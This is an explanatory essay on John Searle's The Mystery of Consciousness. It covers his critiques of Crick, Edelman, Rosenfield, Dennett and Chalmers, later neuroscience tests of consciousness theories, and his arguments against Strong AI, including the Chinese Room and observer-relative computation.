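# John Searle's The Mystery of Consciousness (1997): his case against Crick, Edelman and Penrose, and his view of conscious machines

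## What is the book, and what does Searle say consciousness is?

*The Mystery of Consciousness* (1997) is a 224-page book by the American philosopher John Searle. It grew out of essays for The New York Review of Books in which Searle reviewed recent books on consciousness by six other writers. The first essay, published in two parts on 2 and 16 November 1995, covered five of them, and a separate essay on the sixth, David Chalmers, followed on 6 March 1997. In the preface, part of which is online in Serendip's *Mystery of Consciousness*, Searle says he expanded and revised some of the essays and tried to unify the whole. He added an opening and a closing chapter with his own views. Daniel Dennett and Chalmers had replied sharply in the Review, and the book prints their replies next to the relevant chapters, along with Searle's responses, as Anthony Freeman noted in Times Higher Education's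 *Minding mindlessness* (1998).

The six writers and their books are these:

- Francis Crick, a molecular biologist, traces all of mental life to nerve cells and their molecules in *The Astonishing Hypothesis*.
- Gerald Edelman, a neuroscientist, builds a theory of consciousness on signals that pass back and forth between maps of neurons in *The Remembered Present* and *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*.
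- Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues from Gödel's theorem that no computer could even simulate the mind in *Shadows of the Mind*.
- Daniel Dennett, a philosopher, treats consciousness as a kind of software running on the brain in *Consciousness Explained*.
- David Chalmers, a philosopher, holds that consciousness is a nonphysical feature of the world in *The Conscious Mind*.
- Israel Rosenfield, a former collaborator of Edelman's, draws on cases of brain damage to connect consciousness with memory and the body in *The Strange, Familiar, and Forgotten*.

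Searle taught at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1959 to 2019. He wrote on language (*Speech Acts*, 1969) and on the mind. Outside philosophy he was best known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Berkeley took away his emeritus status in 2019 after finding that he had violated its sexual harassment policies, according to Daily Nous' *John Searle (1932-2025)* (2025). He died at 93 on 17 September 2025, a date given in both Kuhn's *John Searle (1932-2025)* (2025) and the Otago Daily Times' *Obituary*.

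### A feature of the brain

The question that runs through the book is "How exactly do neurobiological processes in the brain cause consciousness?", as Searle (1995) put it in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, the essay that gave the book its title. Nobody knows in any detail, for example, what happens between the moment wine touches the tongue and the moment a person tastes it. Searle thought this the most important problem in the biological sciences, but he admitted that his wording is loaded. To many philosophers and some scientists, "cause" suggests two separate things, the brain and something further that it produces, so they hear in it a form of dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are fundamentally different kinds of thing.

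Searle did not find consciousness hard to define. He offered a common-sense definition, meant to identify what people are talking about rather than to state its underlying essence. By his definition, consciousness is the states of sentience or awareness that begin when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and continue until she falls asleep again, goes into a coma or dies. Dreams count too. Consciousness is either on or off, though while it is on it ranges from drowsiness to full alertness. Searle held that humans and higher animals are conscious, but he saw little use in asking whether fleas are, because no one knew enough biology to say where the cutoff comes.

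Philosophers call the felt qualities of conscious states, such as the redness of red, "qualia". Searle found the term misleading because it suggests that these qualities can be set aside while studying the rest of consciousness. He held that every conscious state has some feel to it, so setting qualia aside would leave nothing to study. For him, the problem of qualia is the problem of consciousness.

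Searle's solution to the mind-body problem is that processes among neurons cause consciousness, and consciousness is itself a feature of the brain. It is puzzling how both can be true, since an effect seems to be something separate from its cause. Searle blamed the puzzle on a narrow picture of causation, drawn from cases where one event causes a later one, as when a shooting causes a death. Many causal explanations do not fit that picture. A table presses on the rug because of gravity, which is not an event. The table is solid because of the way its molecules behave, and its solidity is a feature it has while they behave that way, not a later event or a second object. Searle asked his readers to think of their present state of consciousness in the same way. He also called consciousness an emergent property, meaning one that the behavior of the parts explains although no part has it. For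 example, water is liquid, but a single water molecule is not.

This account places consciousness in the natural world, but it does not explain how neurons cause it. Searle acknowledged this in a later essay, *Why I am not a property dualist*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2012. He claimed to have a simple solution to the philosophical part of the mind-body problem, but said explicitly that it did not solve the neurobiological part.

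### Two kinds of reduction

Searle held that even if neurons explain consciousness completely, consciousness is not just neurons firing. He distinguished two kinds of reduction. An eliminative reduction shows that its object does not really exist. For example, the sun does not really set over Mount Tamalpais; the earth's rotation only makes it appear to. A causal reduction explains its object without denying that it exists. Physics explains why tables are solid, but they are still solid. Searle wanted a causal reduction of consciousness and thought an eliminative one impossible.

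We can eliminate the sunset as an illusion because the sun only seems to set. Searle (1995), in the second part of *The Mystery of Consciousness*, argued that consciousness can't be eliminated this way, because there is no gap between seeming to have a conscious state and having one. If it seems to a person exactly as if she is having a conscious experience, she is having one. She can still be wrong about other things. An amputee who feels pain in a toe he no longer has is mistaken about the toe, but the pain is real.

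Pain also differs from solidity. Searle held that even a perfect neurobiology would leave two distinct features, the pattern of neuron firings and the feeling it causes. He therefore accepted a causal reduction of pain but rejected what he called an ontological one, which would show pain to be nothing besides the firings. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that people who argue this way confuse facts with knowledge of facts. On their reconstruction, Sam knows that his feeling is a pain, does not know that it is a pattern of neuron firings, and wrongly infers that it is not one. Searle agreed that the inference is bad but denied making it. His claim was about what a pain is, regardless of what Sam knows. Few people would say that a perfect physics of the table leaves its solidity as a second feature, and much of Searle's later quarrel with Chalmers comes from this difference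 between pain and solidity.

### Two senses of "subjective"

Searle says pain has a first-person "ontology", or way of existing. It exists only as somebody's experience, whereas nerve pathways exist whether or not anyone experiences them. He asks his readers to pinch the skin of the left forearm. The pressure sets off a sequence of neuron firings that runs up the spine into the thalamus and on to the cortex. A few hundred milliseconds later the reader feels a mild pain. She also acquires a disposition to behave in certain ways, such as answering "yes" if someone asks whether she felt anything. For Searle, the pain is the feeling, which the firings cause and which in turn causes the disposition.

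This can make consciousness sound like an unfit subject for science, which is supposed to be objective. Searle replied that "objective" has two senses. The epistemic sense applies to statements. "Van Gogh died in the south of France" is epistemically objective because whether it is true does not depend on anyone's attitudes. (It is in fact false, since Van Gogh died at Auvers-sur-Oise, near Paris, but a false statement can still be epistemically objective.) "Van Gogh was a better painter than Renoir" is epistemically subjective because it depends at least partly on the preferences of whoever is judging. The ontological sense applies to things. Mountains are ontologically objective, while pains are ontologically subjective.

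A fact can be epistemically objective even when it is about something ontologically subjective. The fact that a certain patient has back pain is an example, and doctors deal with such facts every day. Science requires epistemic objectivity, but this does not restrict what it can study. Searle traced Dennett's denial that qualia exist to a failure to distinguish the two senses. The distinction is sound whether or not he was right about Dennett, and he relies on it heavily in the rest of the book.

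### Strong AI and Weak AI

Searle also sorts the writers he discusses by their attitude to computers. Strong AI, in his usage, is the view that a mind is nothing but a computer program, so anything running the right program would have a mind. Weak AI is the more modest view that computers are useful for simulating minds, as they are for simulating weather or the flow of money in an economy. Searle thinks we shouldn't expect a simulated mental state to be a mental state, just as we don't expect a simulated explosion to blow anything up.

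Searle rejected Strong AI and accepted Weak AI. He read Edelman, who used computer models heavily in brain research, as taking the same position. He classed Dennett as a defender of a version of Strong AI. Penrose rejected even Weak AI. Dennett disputed part of this classification in a letter to The New York Review of Books, claiming that computational neuroscience is itself a brand of Strong AI and that Edelman and Crick were both practicing it. Searle answered that nothing in their writings supported this, and that both men had since confirmed his reading to him.

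### Can consciousness depend on experience and be independent of observers?

Freeman, the managing editor of the Journal of Consciousness Studies, thought that Searle fared no better than the writers he criticized. In his Times Higher Education review, Freeman objected that Searle makes two incompatible claims about consciousness. Searle relies on its having a first-person ontology when he argues against Chalmers, so that it "only exists when it is experienced", but against Dennett he counts it among the real features of the world "that exist independently of observers".

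I do not think the contradiction is there, although the wording invites the charge. -

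## What did Searle find missing in the brain theories of Crick, Edelman and Rosenfield?

Crick and Edelman both tried to explain consciousness by what neurons do, and Searle thought this was the right approach. But he objected that each described how a conscious brain works without explaining why those workings produce any feeling. Rosenfield had a different aim, and Searle treated his book more as a source of suggestions than as a rival theory.

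### The binding problem and 40 hertz

A person listening to a friend sees and hears one friend, but no single part of her brain handles all of him. Neurons in one area of the visual cortex respond to the movement of his face, neurons in another to its color, and neurons in the auditory cortex to his words. The binding problem is how the brain joins these responses into one experience. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), Crick and his long-time collaborator Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, pointed out that the brain cannot keep a separate neuron for every object a person might see, because there are far too many combinations of color, depth, movement and position. Familiar objects such as letters may rely on neurons that already have strong connections with each other. Unfamiliar combinations are harder, because the brain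 has to bind their features quickly and only temporarily.

Crick and Koch thought the answer might lie in the timing of neural firing. Experimenters had found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that fired rhythmically, at about 40 times a second (40 hertz) but anywhere from 35 to 75. In one experiment, two neurons 7 millimeters apart fired in closer synchrony when a single moving bar set them off than when two separate bars did. Crick and Koch proposed that attention selects an object and that the neurons responding to its various features then fire in synchrony. On their account, this firing puts the object into working memory, which can hold a telephone number for a few seconds, and the viewer is aware of it. There was little evidence for the last step, because most of the cats were under light anesthetic and nobody knew how aware they were.

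In *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, Crick guessed that consciousness depends on circuits joining the cortex to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and suggested that synchronized firing in these circuits might be the key. Searle admired his willingness to speculate but objected that Crick defined the binding problem as how neurons become active as a unit. For Searle, the problem is how the brain produces a unified experience, and synchronized firing is only one possible answer.

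### Correlates and causes

Searle's more serious objections to Crick were philosophical. Crick took the problem of qualia to be mainly that people can't convey exactly how red looks to them. Searle replied that communication is a small part of the problem, since he knew his own experience of red about as well as anyone could and still had no idea how neuron firings produced it. This is a fair criticism of the passage he quotes, but Crick had not missed the larger problem altogether. In 1990 Crick and Koch set aside whether two people see the same red, but said that any adequate theory should explain how we see color at all.

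Searle also accused Crick of arguing for eliminative reduction, which shows a thing to be an illusion, when his actual work offered a causal explanation. Crick wrote that a person's joys and sorrows are "no more than" the behavior of nerve cells and their molecules. But he also called complex sensations emergent properties of the brain, and he never tried to show that consciousness does not exist. Searle thought Crick really meant the causal explanation, and he advised readers to skip the philosophy and learn from the science.

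Searle's most important objection for the science is that Crick was looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, and correlations by themselves explain nothing. The sight of lightning is correlated with the sound of thunder, but we don't understand the connection until we have a causal theory. If 40-hertz firing between thalamus and cortex turned out always to accompany consciousness, Searle would have called that a tremendous step forward. But it would be like learning that cars move when hydrocarbons burn under the hood, without learning how the burning turns the wheels.

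A correlate might not even be a cause. In *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, Gallotto, Sack and colleagues (2017) note that brain activity accompanying an experience could be a prerequisite of the experience, its basis, or one of its consequences. Researchers usually can't tell which from a single experiment.

Still, we can learn that a correlation is causal before we know the mechanism. Someone who drains the tank and finds that the car won't start has learned that fuel is a cause of its movement, even if she has never heard of pistons. In *Consciousness*, a review of a book by Koch, Searle (2005) later included this step in the usual order of science: finding a correlation, testing whether it is causal, and then developing a theory of how the cause works. On that view, Crick was right to begin with correlates but would have been wrong to stop there. Crick and Koch (2003)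 had already written in *A framework for consciousness* that they hoped to explain the correlates in causal terms, and that this would make the problem of qualia clearer.

### Maps, selection and reentry

Edelman instead started by asking how the brain sorts an unlabeled world into trees, horses and cups without a program or a little person inside to do it. His explanation, as Searle sets it out, begins with maps. A map is a sheet of neurons whose points correspond to points on a sheet of receptors, such as the retina or the skin. The visual cortex alone has more than thirty maps.

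The brain also starts with far more groups of neurons than it will keep, each containing hundreds to millions of cells. Some groups grow stronger and others die out, much as in natural selection. In some parts, as many as 70 percent of the neurons die before the brain matures. Edelman concluded that the brain develops by selecting among the groups it already has, rather than by taking instruction from its environment.

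The most important idea in Edelman's theory is reentry. Map A sends signals to map B, and B sends signals back, along many parallel paths at once, which is why Edelman insisted that reentry is more than feedback. One map might detect the edges of an object and another its movement, and the signals between them allow a third to determine its shape. The brain can then represent a whole object even though the processing is spread over many areas.

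None of this involves consciousness yet. Edelman's group built Darwin III, a computer model of a robot that learns to categorize things by these mechanisms, and Searle thought its success made the hypothesis at least plausible. To get from there to what Edelman called primary consciousness, meaning simple sensations and perceptual experiences, a brain must meet six conditions:

1. It has a memory that actively recategorizes things in the light of earlier categories, instead of storing records.
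2. It can learn, which requires values, such as preferring warmth to cold.
3. It can tell the organism it belongs to from the rest of the world, though it needs no concept of a self to do this.
4. It can categorize successive events in time and form concepts.
5. It has a special memory that matches values to past categories. This memory comes from continuing interaction between the system in item 4 and those in items 1 to 3.
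6. Reentrant connections join this special memory to the systems that categorize what the animal is perceiving now.

Edelman held that the conditions are together sufficient for primary consciousness once the connections in item 6 are working. Higher-order consciousness comes later, in animals that acquire a concept of the self through social life and eventually develop language.

### Could such a brain feel nothing?

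Searle called Edelman's theory the most thorough neurobiological account of consciousness he had seen. He objected that Edelman specifies each of his six conditions for consciousness only by its structure and function. As far as the theory shows, a brain could meet all six and be totally unconscious. The conditions therefore can't be what consciousness consists of. They might cause it, but then Edelman needs to explain how.

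Edelman knew about the problem and gave two answers. In *The Remembered Present* he wrote that science cannot explain why warm feels warm, and that we should not expect it to. Searle thought a neuroscience of consciousness should explain exactly that. In *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* Edelman argued that no two people have the same qualia, so science, which deals in generalities, cannot account for them. Searle replied that no two people have the same fingerprints either, yet scientists can still explain skin. The comparison is a good one, because a theory could explain how brains cause pain without explaining why one person's pain differs slightly from another's.

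The weaker part of Searle's case is the claim that a brain "might" have all these features and feel nothing. He rejected a similar argument in *How to study consciousness scientifically* (Searle, 1998). Some people think consciousness has no evolutionary function because we can imagine unconscious beings that behave just as we do. Searle replies that we can also imagine birds flying without wings, and we learn nothing from this about what wings are for. A defender of Edelman could similarly reply that perhaps we can imagine Edelman's brain without consciousness, but it doesn't follow that nature could produce one. Searle partly anticipated this objection. He allowed that someone might argue that any brain with all this apparatus would have to be conscious, but said he would still want to know how the apparatus produced consciousness. He also asked whether brains with these mechanisms are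 in fact conscious and brains without them are not, which is a question for experiment.

Searle had presented the robot Darwin III as Weak AI. Dennett disputed this in a letter to The New York Review of Books, reporting that Edelman had insisted to him that the robot's intentionality was as real as any on the planet. (Intentionality is the way thoughts and perceptions are about things.) Dennett added that Edelman had accepted the Chinese Room argument for a while but had probably since changed his mind. Searle relied on private confirmation from Edelman, but he did not mention the robot. Neither man printed Edelman's words, so we can't tell from the letters what Edelman thought by the end of 1995. Edelman's books are better evidence, and according to Searle's review, he accepts the Chinese Room argument in them.

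### Memory and the body image

Rosenfield also connected consciousness with memory, which he regarded as an activity. Someone who pictures a scene from childhood forms a new image rather than retrieving a stored one, and it counts as a memory because it belongs to her sense of self. That sense depends in turn on the body image, the brain's constantly changing representation of the whole body. Searle explains the body image with sciatica, in which a nerve in the spine sets off neurons that make a patient feel pain in his leg although nothing is wrong there. Rosenfield's evidence came from patients in whom the connections between body, memory and self had broken down. Madame I could not tell where her arms and legs were, did not feel pain, could not recall her experiences normally, and kept touching herself to make sure she still existed. Madame W, whose left hand was paralyzed, told her doctor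 that the hand was his, and answered "Perhaps" when he remarked that he must then have three hands.

Rosenfield wrote that newborn babies are "probably not conscious". Searle thought he could not mean this literally and read the book as a theory of normal, coherent human consciousness, not of sentience as such. Rosenfield's patients support this charitable reading. Madame I had lost a great deal, but she was awake and worried about whether she existed. Crick and Koch had also noted that people who can no longer form lasting memories of events seem otherwise fully conscious, though they knew of no conscious person who had lost every form of short-term memory. So some kind of memory may be necessary for consciousness, but Rosenfield's cases do not explain how a brain produces feeling. Searle did not fault him for this, since Rosenfield was not trying to explain it. He took from the book the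 suggestion that the experience of one's own body is the central reference point of all consciousness.

### How much must an explanation explain?

Dennett thought Searle's demand was impossible to satisfy, writing in The New York Review of Books that Edelman's theory was not about "Searle's brand of consciousness" and that no scientific theory could be. *Where does Awareness Dawn?*, a review of Searle's book, makes a milder complaint: in criticizing reentry, Searle confuses giving an explanation with giving an ultimate explanation. Every explanation leaves something unexplained. Gravity explains why a table presses on a rug (Searle's own example), even for someone who cannot explain gravity. Perhaps reentry explains consciousness in the same way, and why reentry should feel like anything is a separate question.

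Searle did not think he was asking for anything unusual, and in 1998 he gave the heart as his model. Once we understand how the heart contracts, we see that blood must flow through the arteries. He guessed that a good theory of the brain would make consciousness seem just as unavoidable, and that our sense of mystery would then go away. Science had overcome such difficulties before, when Newtonian mechanics had no place for electromagnetism and nineteenth-century chemistry could not make clear how life might be chemical. Searle's demand does not require an ultimate explanation, since physiology can explain how the heart pumps blood without explaining why matter exists.

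The heart is an easy case because a contracting muscle and flowing blood are both matter in motion, and mechanics explains how one causes the other. But if pain is a separate feature from neuron firings, as Searle held, it is hard to see what fact about neurons could make pain look inevitable. He admitted that we were a long way from knowing even what form the explanation would take. Dennett's claim of "no scientific theory" is too strong, because the history Searle cites includes other problems that once looked unsolvable. But Searle gave scientists no test of success except that the mystery disappears, and Edelman could fairly have asked for a better one.

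### What became of the theories

By 2003 Crick and Koch had given up the strongest form of their idea, that 40-hertz firing was sufficient for consciousness. They now pictured groups of neurons forming temporary coalitions that compete much like parties in an election. The winning coalition embodies what the person is conscious of, and an object's features are bound together when their neurons belong to the same coalition. Synchronized firing may help a new coalition win, but it might not be needed for a simple scene with little competition.

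Later evidence also counts against 40 hertz as a signature of consciousness. Gallotto and colleagues review many experiments on gamma activity, which ranges from roughly 30 to 100 hertz. In some of them, synchrony accompanies awareness. For example, words produce a brief burst of synchrony across distant parts of the brain only when people consciously see them. But gamma activity can persist or even increase under anesthesia and during seizures, when people are not conscious.

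Reentry has lasted better, at least as an account of how brain areas work together. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, reviewed the evidence gathered since Edelman first proposed it in the late 1970s and ranked it among the most important integrative mechanisms in vertebrate brains. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* (2017) disagrees, calling the concept highly abstract and denying that anyone has observed the neural phenomena behind it. Crick had once mocked Edelman's theory as "neural Edelmanism", according to the obituary *Darwin's neuroscientist* (2014), but the two camps' views later drew closer. Edelman and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi later proposed that consciousness depends on a "dynamic core" of neural activity that is both unified and highly varied, as *Consciousness and complexity* recounts, and Crick and Koch found this very similar to their coalitions.

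Tononi later developed integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself and places it mainly at the back of the cortex. Its best-known rival, global neuronal workspace theory, holds that we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a major role. The Cogitate Consortium tested the two theories against each other and reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and only the neutral researchers collected and analyzed the data.

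The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for a few targets. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. There were three main predictions to test:

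| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex as well | Electrodes distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back and about 70% in prefrontal cortex, but only those at the back revealed which way a face was turned |
| How does activity follow the experience over time? | It lasts as long as the experience | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it goes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the picture's duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both predicted bursts |
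| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Prefrontal and category-selective areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory; a second measure found brief links of both kinds |

Both theories therefore got some things right and failed on points their own supporters had called important. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that workspace supporters have published their own interpretation of the data. Several of the researchers involved are now preparing to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, following the plan in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

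The experiment bears on both Crick's and Edelman's theories, though it was not designed to test either. The researchers found no sustained gamma synchrony within the back of the cortex while people looked at a picture. This counts against the idea that a steady 40-hertz rhythm holds an experience together, though it fits Crick and Koch's later view that a single object may not need one. Ferrante and colleagues say their findings may also matter for theories that locate consciousness in signals looping back within the visual cortex. Edelman's reentry runs between many more areas, so the experiment tests his theory indirectly at best.

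The study does not supply what Searle wanted either. The researchers tested the theories' predictions about where and when brain activity accompanies an experience, and said that the theories' mathematical and computational cores are difficult to test directly. Their participants were also awake throughout, so an objection Searle raised against Koch in 2005 applies here too. A person who wakes in a dark, silent room is already fully conscious before she sees anything, so turning on the light changes her consciousness rather than creating it. Experiments on what awake people see may therefore never reveal how the brain becomes conscious. Searle argued that if the neural correlate of seeing red is enough by itself, as the approach he was criticizing implies, then producing it in an otherwise unconscious person should give her a sudden flash of red before she lapses back into unconsciousness.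 He doubted that the brain works that way, but said that only further research could settle it.

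## Does the book say that a machine could be conscious?

Searle thought a machine could in principle be conscious, since he regarded the brain itself as a machine made of organic parts. But he didn't think a machine could be conscious merely because it ran the right program. He therefore rejected Strong AI, the view that the right program is enough, whatever machinery runs it. He gave two arguments against this view in the first of his 1995 essays.

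### The Chinese Room

A man who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass him small bunches of symbols. He looks up what to do with them and passes other symbols back. He doesn't know it, but the symbols coming in are questions and the ones going out are correct answers. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese just by running that program, because it has nothing the man lacks. He put the argument in three premises:

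1. Programs are syntactical, meaning that they consist of rules for manipulating symbols regardless of what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have a semantics. When people think in English, they know what the words mean.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough for it.

It follows that programs are not minds. The story of the room supports the third premise.

In the most common objection, the systems reply, critics concede that the man doesn't understand Chinese but suggest that the larger system he is part of might (*The Chinese Room Argument*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Searle answered in 1980 that the man could memorize the rules and symbols and still not understand. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, compared the room to one computer running two programs. The man's brain and the marks on paper have different causal organizations,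 so Chalmers would expect two minds, and asking the man what he understands would tell us about only one of them.

The Chinese Room argument, even if it succeeds, is about understanding rather than consciousness. Searle insisted on this in The New York Review of Books, where he complained that Dennett had misread him. He later extended the conclusion to consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the original argument does not directly support that. A pain doesn't seem to mean anything, so perhaps a machine could be in pain without understanding anything. Searle could repeat the thought experiment with a program for pain, and the man following it would presumably not feel any. But a defender of the systems reply would answer, as before, that the whole system could feel pain even if the man doesn't.

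### The open window

By 1995 Searle thought he had conceded too much in the Chinese Room argument, where he accepted that computers manipulate symbols and questioned only whether this was enough for a mind. His second argument, which he called deeper, is that nothing is a computer by its physics alone. The electrical pulses in a computer, like ink marks on a page, are symbols because people made them to use as symbols. Computation is therefore observer-relative, except in a few cases such as a person consciously adding 2 and 2. Searle's example was the window in front of him, which is a very simple computer if open counts as 1 and closed as 0. The brain is a computer in this trivial sense too, but so is everything else. Searle concluded that Strong AI was incoherent rather than merely false.

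In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle had gone further. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

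Chalmers objected that running a program takes much more than this. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012), written in 1993, defines what it is for a physical system to implement a computation. We must be able to match the system's states to the computation's states so that, whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the matching physical state reliably causes the next one. This has to hold for every transition in the program, including those that never come up on a particular run. If the user had pressed another key, WordStar would have done something different, but nothing in the wall ensures that its molecules would have changed in a matching way.

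Chalmers illustrated how hard this requirement is to meet with a computation that has 1,000 parts, each of which can have 10 values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and each must lead to the right successor out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states will do this is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Chalmers accepted that every object implements some trivial computation, and that a laptop implements many at once. But our choice of which computation to describe doesn't affect whether the laptop implements it.

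Chalmers had to tighten the definition because the philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that a rock implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers found that Putnam was nearly right about automata that take no input. Any object implements all of them if it contains a clock, which runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. He therefore required the computation's states to have many parts, each matched to a separate region of the object. This excludes rocks and walls, but not some strange systems in which every part records the whole previous state. Such a system with just three parts would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps. Chalmers conceded that the definition needs a further condition to exclude these systems.

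Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argued against the requirement about transitions that never happen. He argued that, over a limited period, any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton on a particular run. If consciousness depends only on what actually happens in a brain, it is hard to see how events that never happen could explain why a brain is conscious and a rock is not.

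Searle had already granted that a stricter definition, with causal conditions, would probably stop the wall from running every program. He thought this made no difference, because a physical state would still be computational only if somebody assigned it a role. I'd put the point against him this way: -

 a computer has a causal structure that the wall lacks, and no observer put that difference there. Searle may refuse to call the structure computation, but a defender of Strong AI can drop the word and say that the structure is what makes a mind. In an earlier exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle had said only that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question whether brains are intrinsically computers. Chalmers's definition is a good candidate for one.

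### Dennett's virtual machine

Searle thought the observer argument was devastating to Dennett, who treats consciousness as software. A computer can simulate another computer of a different design, which programmers call a virtual machine. The virtual machine exists in patterns of activity rather than in the wiring. The brain does many things at once, but Dennett thinks a conscious mind is a virtual machine that works more like an ordinary computer, one step at a time. This virtual machine is built largely from "memes", units of culture such as tunes and catchphrases that spread by imitation. If computers exist only relative to interpreters, nobody could simply discover that the brain is running such a machine.

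Searle mainly objected that Dennett's theory leaves out feeling. When a person pinches her arm, Dennett's account includes the pressure on her skin, her disposition to report a pinch, and a state in between that distinguishes one pressure from another, as a machine might. Searle found no felt pain in it. Other critics had objected that Dennett could not tell people from zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Dennett replied that such zombies are impossible, because any machine that behaved like us would be conscious just as we are. Searle took this to mean that we are all zombies, since on Dennett's view no one has inner feelings.

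Dennett held to his position in his letter to The New York Review of Books, where he wanted to overturn the intuition that we know what we are talking about when we speak of the feeling of pain. Searle answered that the existence of his pain was not an intuition, because seeming to be in pain is being in pain. He also said that Dennett denied the existence of consciousness. Dennett would not have put it that way. He believed in consciousness and thought science could explain it, but he denied that it was what Searle said it was.

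Searle and Dennett also argued about the Chinese Room. Searle asked why Dennett had never said which premise he rejected, and guessed that it was the premise that minds have contents. Dennett replied that he had rejected all three premises years earlier. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) agreed that a program sitting on a shelf has no meaning. But he thought that a program running on a suitable, fast enough machine has derived meaning, which he thought was the only kind. He doubted that programs are purely formal, because without some details of the machine they are just inert marks. He also denied that minds have intrinsic contents.

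Searle reread the chapter and said that Dennett had made no serious effort to attack the premises. This is unfair, because Dennett gave a reason for rejecting each one, though briefly and drawing on other chapters. But Searle had guessed well which premise Dennett's case mostly depends on denying, because a running program can have everything a mind has only if minds have no intrinsic meaning.

### Replacing neurons with chips

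Chalmers agreed with Searle that feelings exist and are irreducible, but he thought any system with the right functional organization would have them, whatever it was made of. Functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects linking a system's inputs, inner states and outputs. In principle, silicon chips could have the same organization as a brain, and so could the population of China, with one citizen standing in for each neuron. Many people find a conscious nation absurd. Chalmers replied that a conscious mass of neurons is no less surprising, yet brains are conscious.

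Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued for this view by supposing that it is false. He imagined a robot with chips in place of neurons, organized exactly like his own brain but feeling nothing. He then imagined replacing his neurons with chips one at a time, each responding to its neighbors just as the neuron did. His behavior never changes, but by the end he feels nothing. Either his consciousness vanishes suddenly when a single neuron is replaced, which would be a jump unlike any in the known laws of nature, or it fades gradually.

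Chalmers calls the person halfway through the replacement "Joe". At a basketball game, Joe describes the uniforms as bright red and yellow, but he sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a mild twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded the chips would preserve Joe's experiences. He offered this as a plausibility argument rather than a proof. In a companion argument, a switch passes control back and forth between part of a person's brain and a silicon copy. If the copy produced different experiences, an apple might change from red to blue and back in the person's experience without the person noticing.

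Searle had imagined a similar replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), but his patient, unlike Joe, is not mistaken about his experience. He realizes he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replied that such a brain could not form the new thought "I can't see anything". The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle did not suppose that the chips were doing the thinking. This is a serious difficulty for Searle because he held that neuron firings cause conscious thoughts, and the patient's horror would be a new thought without any new firings to cause it.

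In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, Searle (1997) objected that the fading argument begs the question. He thought we can imagine a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but has nothing like the brain structure needed for consciousness, and that nothing in Chalmers's argument showed such a robot to be impossible. In *Consciousness and the Philosophers*, Chalmers and Searle (1997) then disagreed about what it means to notice a change. Searle pointed out that someone could notice his experience fading without behaving as if he had.

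The charge is only partly fair. Chalmers did not assume his conclusion, and he gave reasons for his premise that a rational person is not hopelessly wrong about her own experience. But he also assumed that what Joe believes depends on how Joe's parts are organized. Searle had no reason to grant this, because he held that only systems capable of consciousness have beliefs. Mogensen resists the argument differently in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, partly by appealing to the idea that consciousness is vague.

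Searle also tended to treat functional organization as if it were just behavior. He cited patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome who are fully conscious but so paralyzed that doctors think they are brain-dead, and said they had the same functional organization as unconscious people. Chalmers answered that only their outward behavior is the same, since a great deal is going on inside their heads. Chalmers was right, and the same is true of Searle's robot, which may behave like a person without being organized like one.

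Searle's objection about thermostats was more successful. Chalmers had explored the idea that consciousness accompanies information, defined so broadly that any physical difference that has an effect counts. A thermostat has information in this sense, and in part of his book Chalmers asks what it is like to be one. Searle found this absurd. He said that "thermostat" does not even name a type of physical object, because a metal strip, a tube of mercury or a person watching a thermometer can all do the job. Chalmers protested that he was agnostic about whether thermostats are conscious and thought the information theory more likely wrong than right. His argument about chips doesn't depend on whether thermostats are conscious, because a thermostat is not organized anything like a brain.

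### What a conscious machine would need

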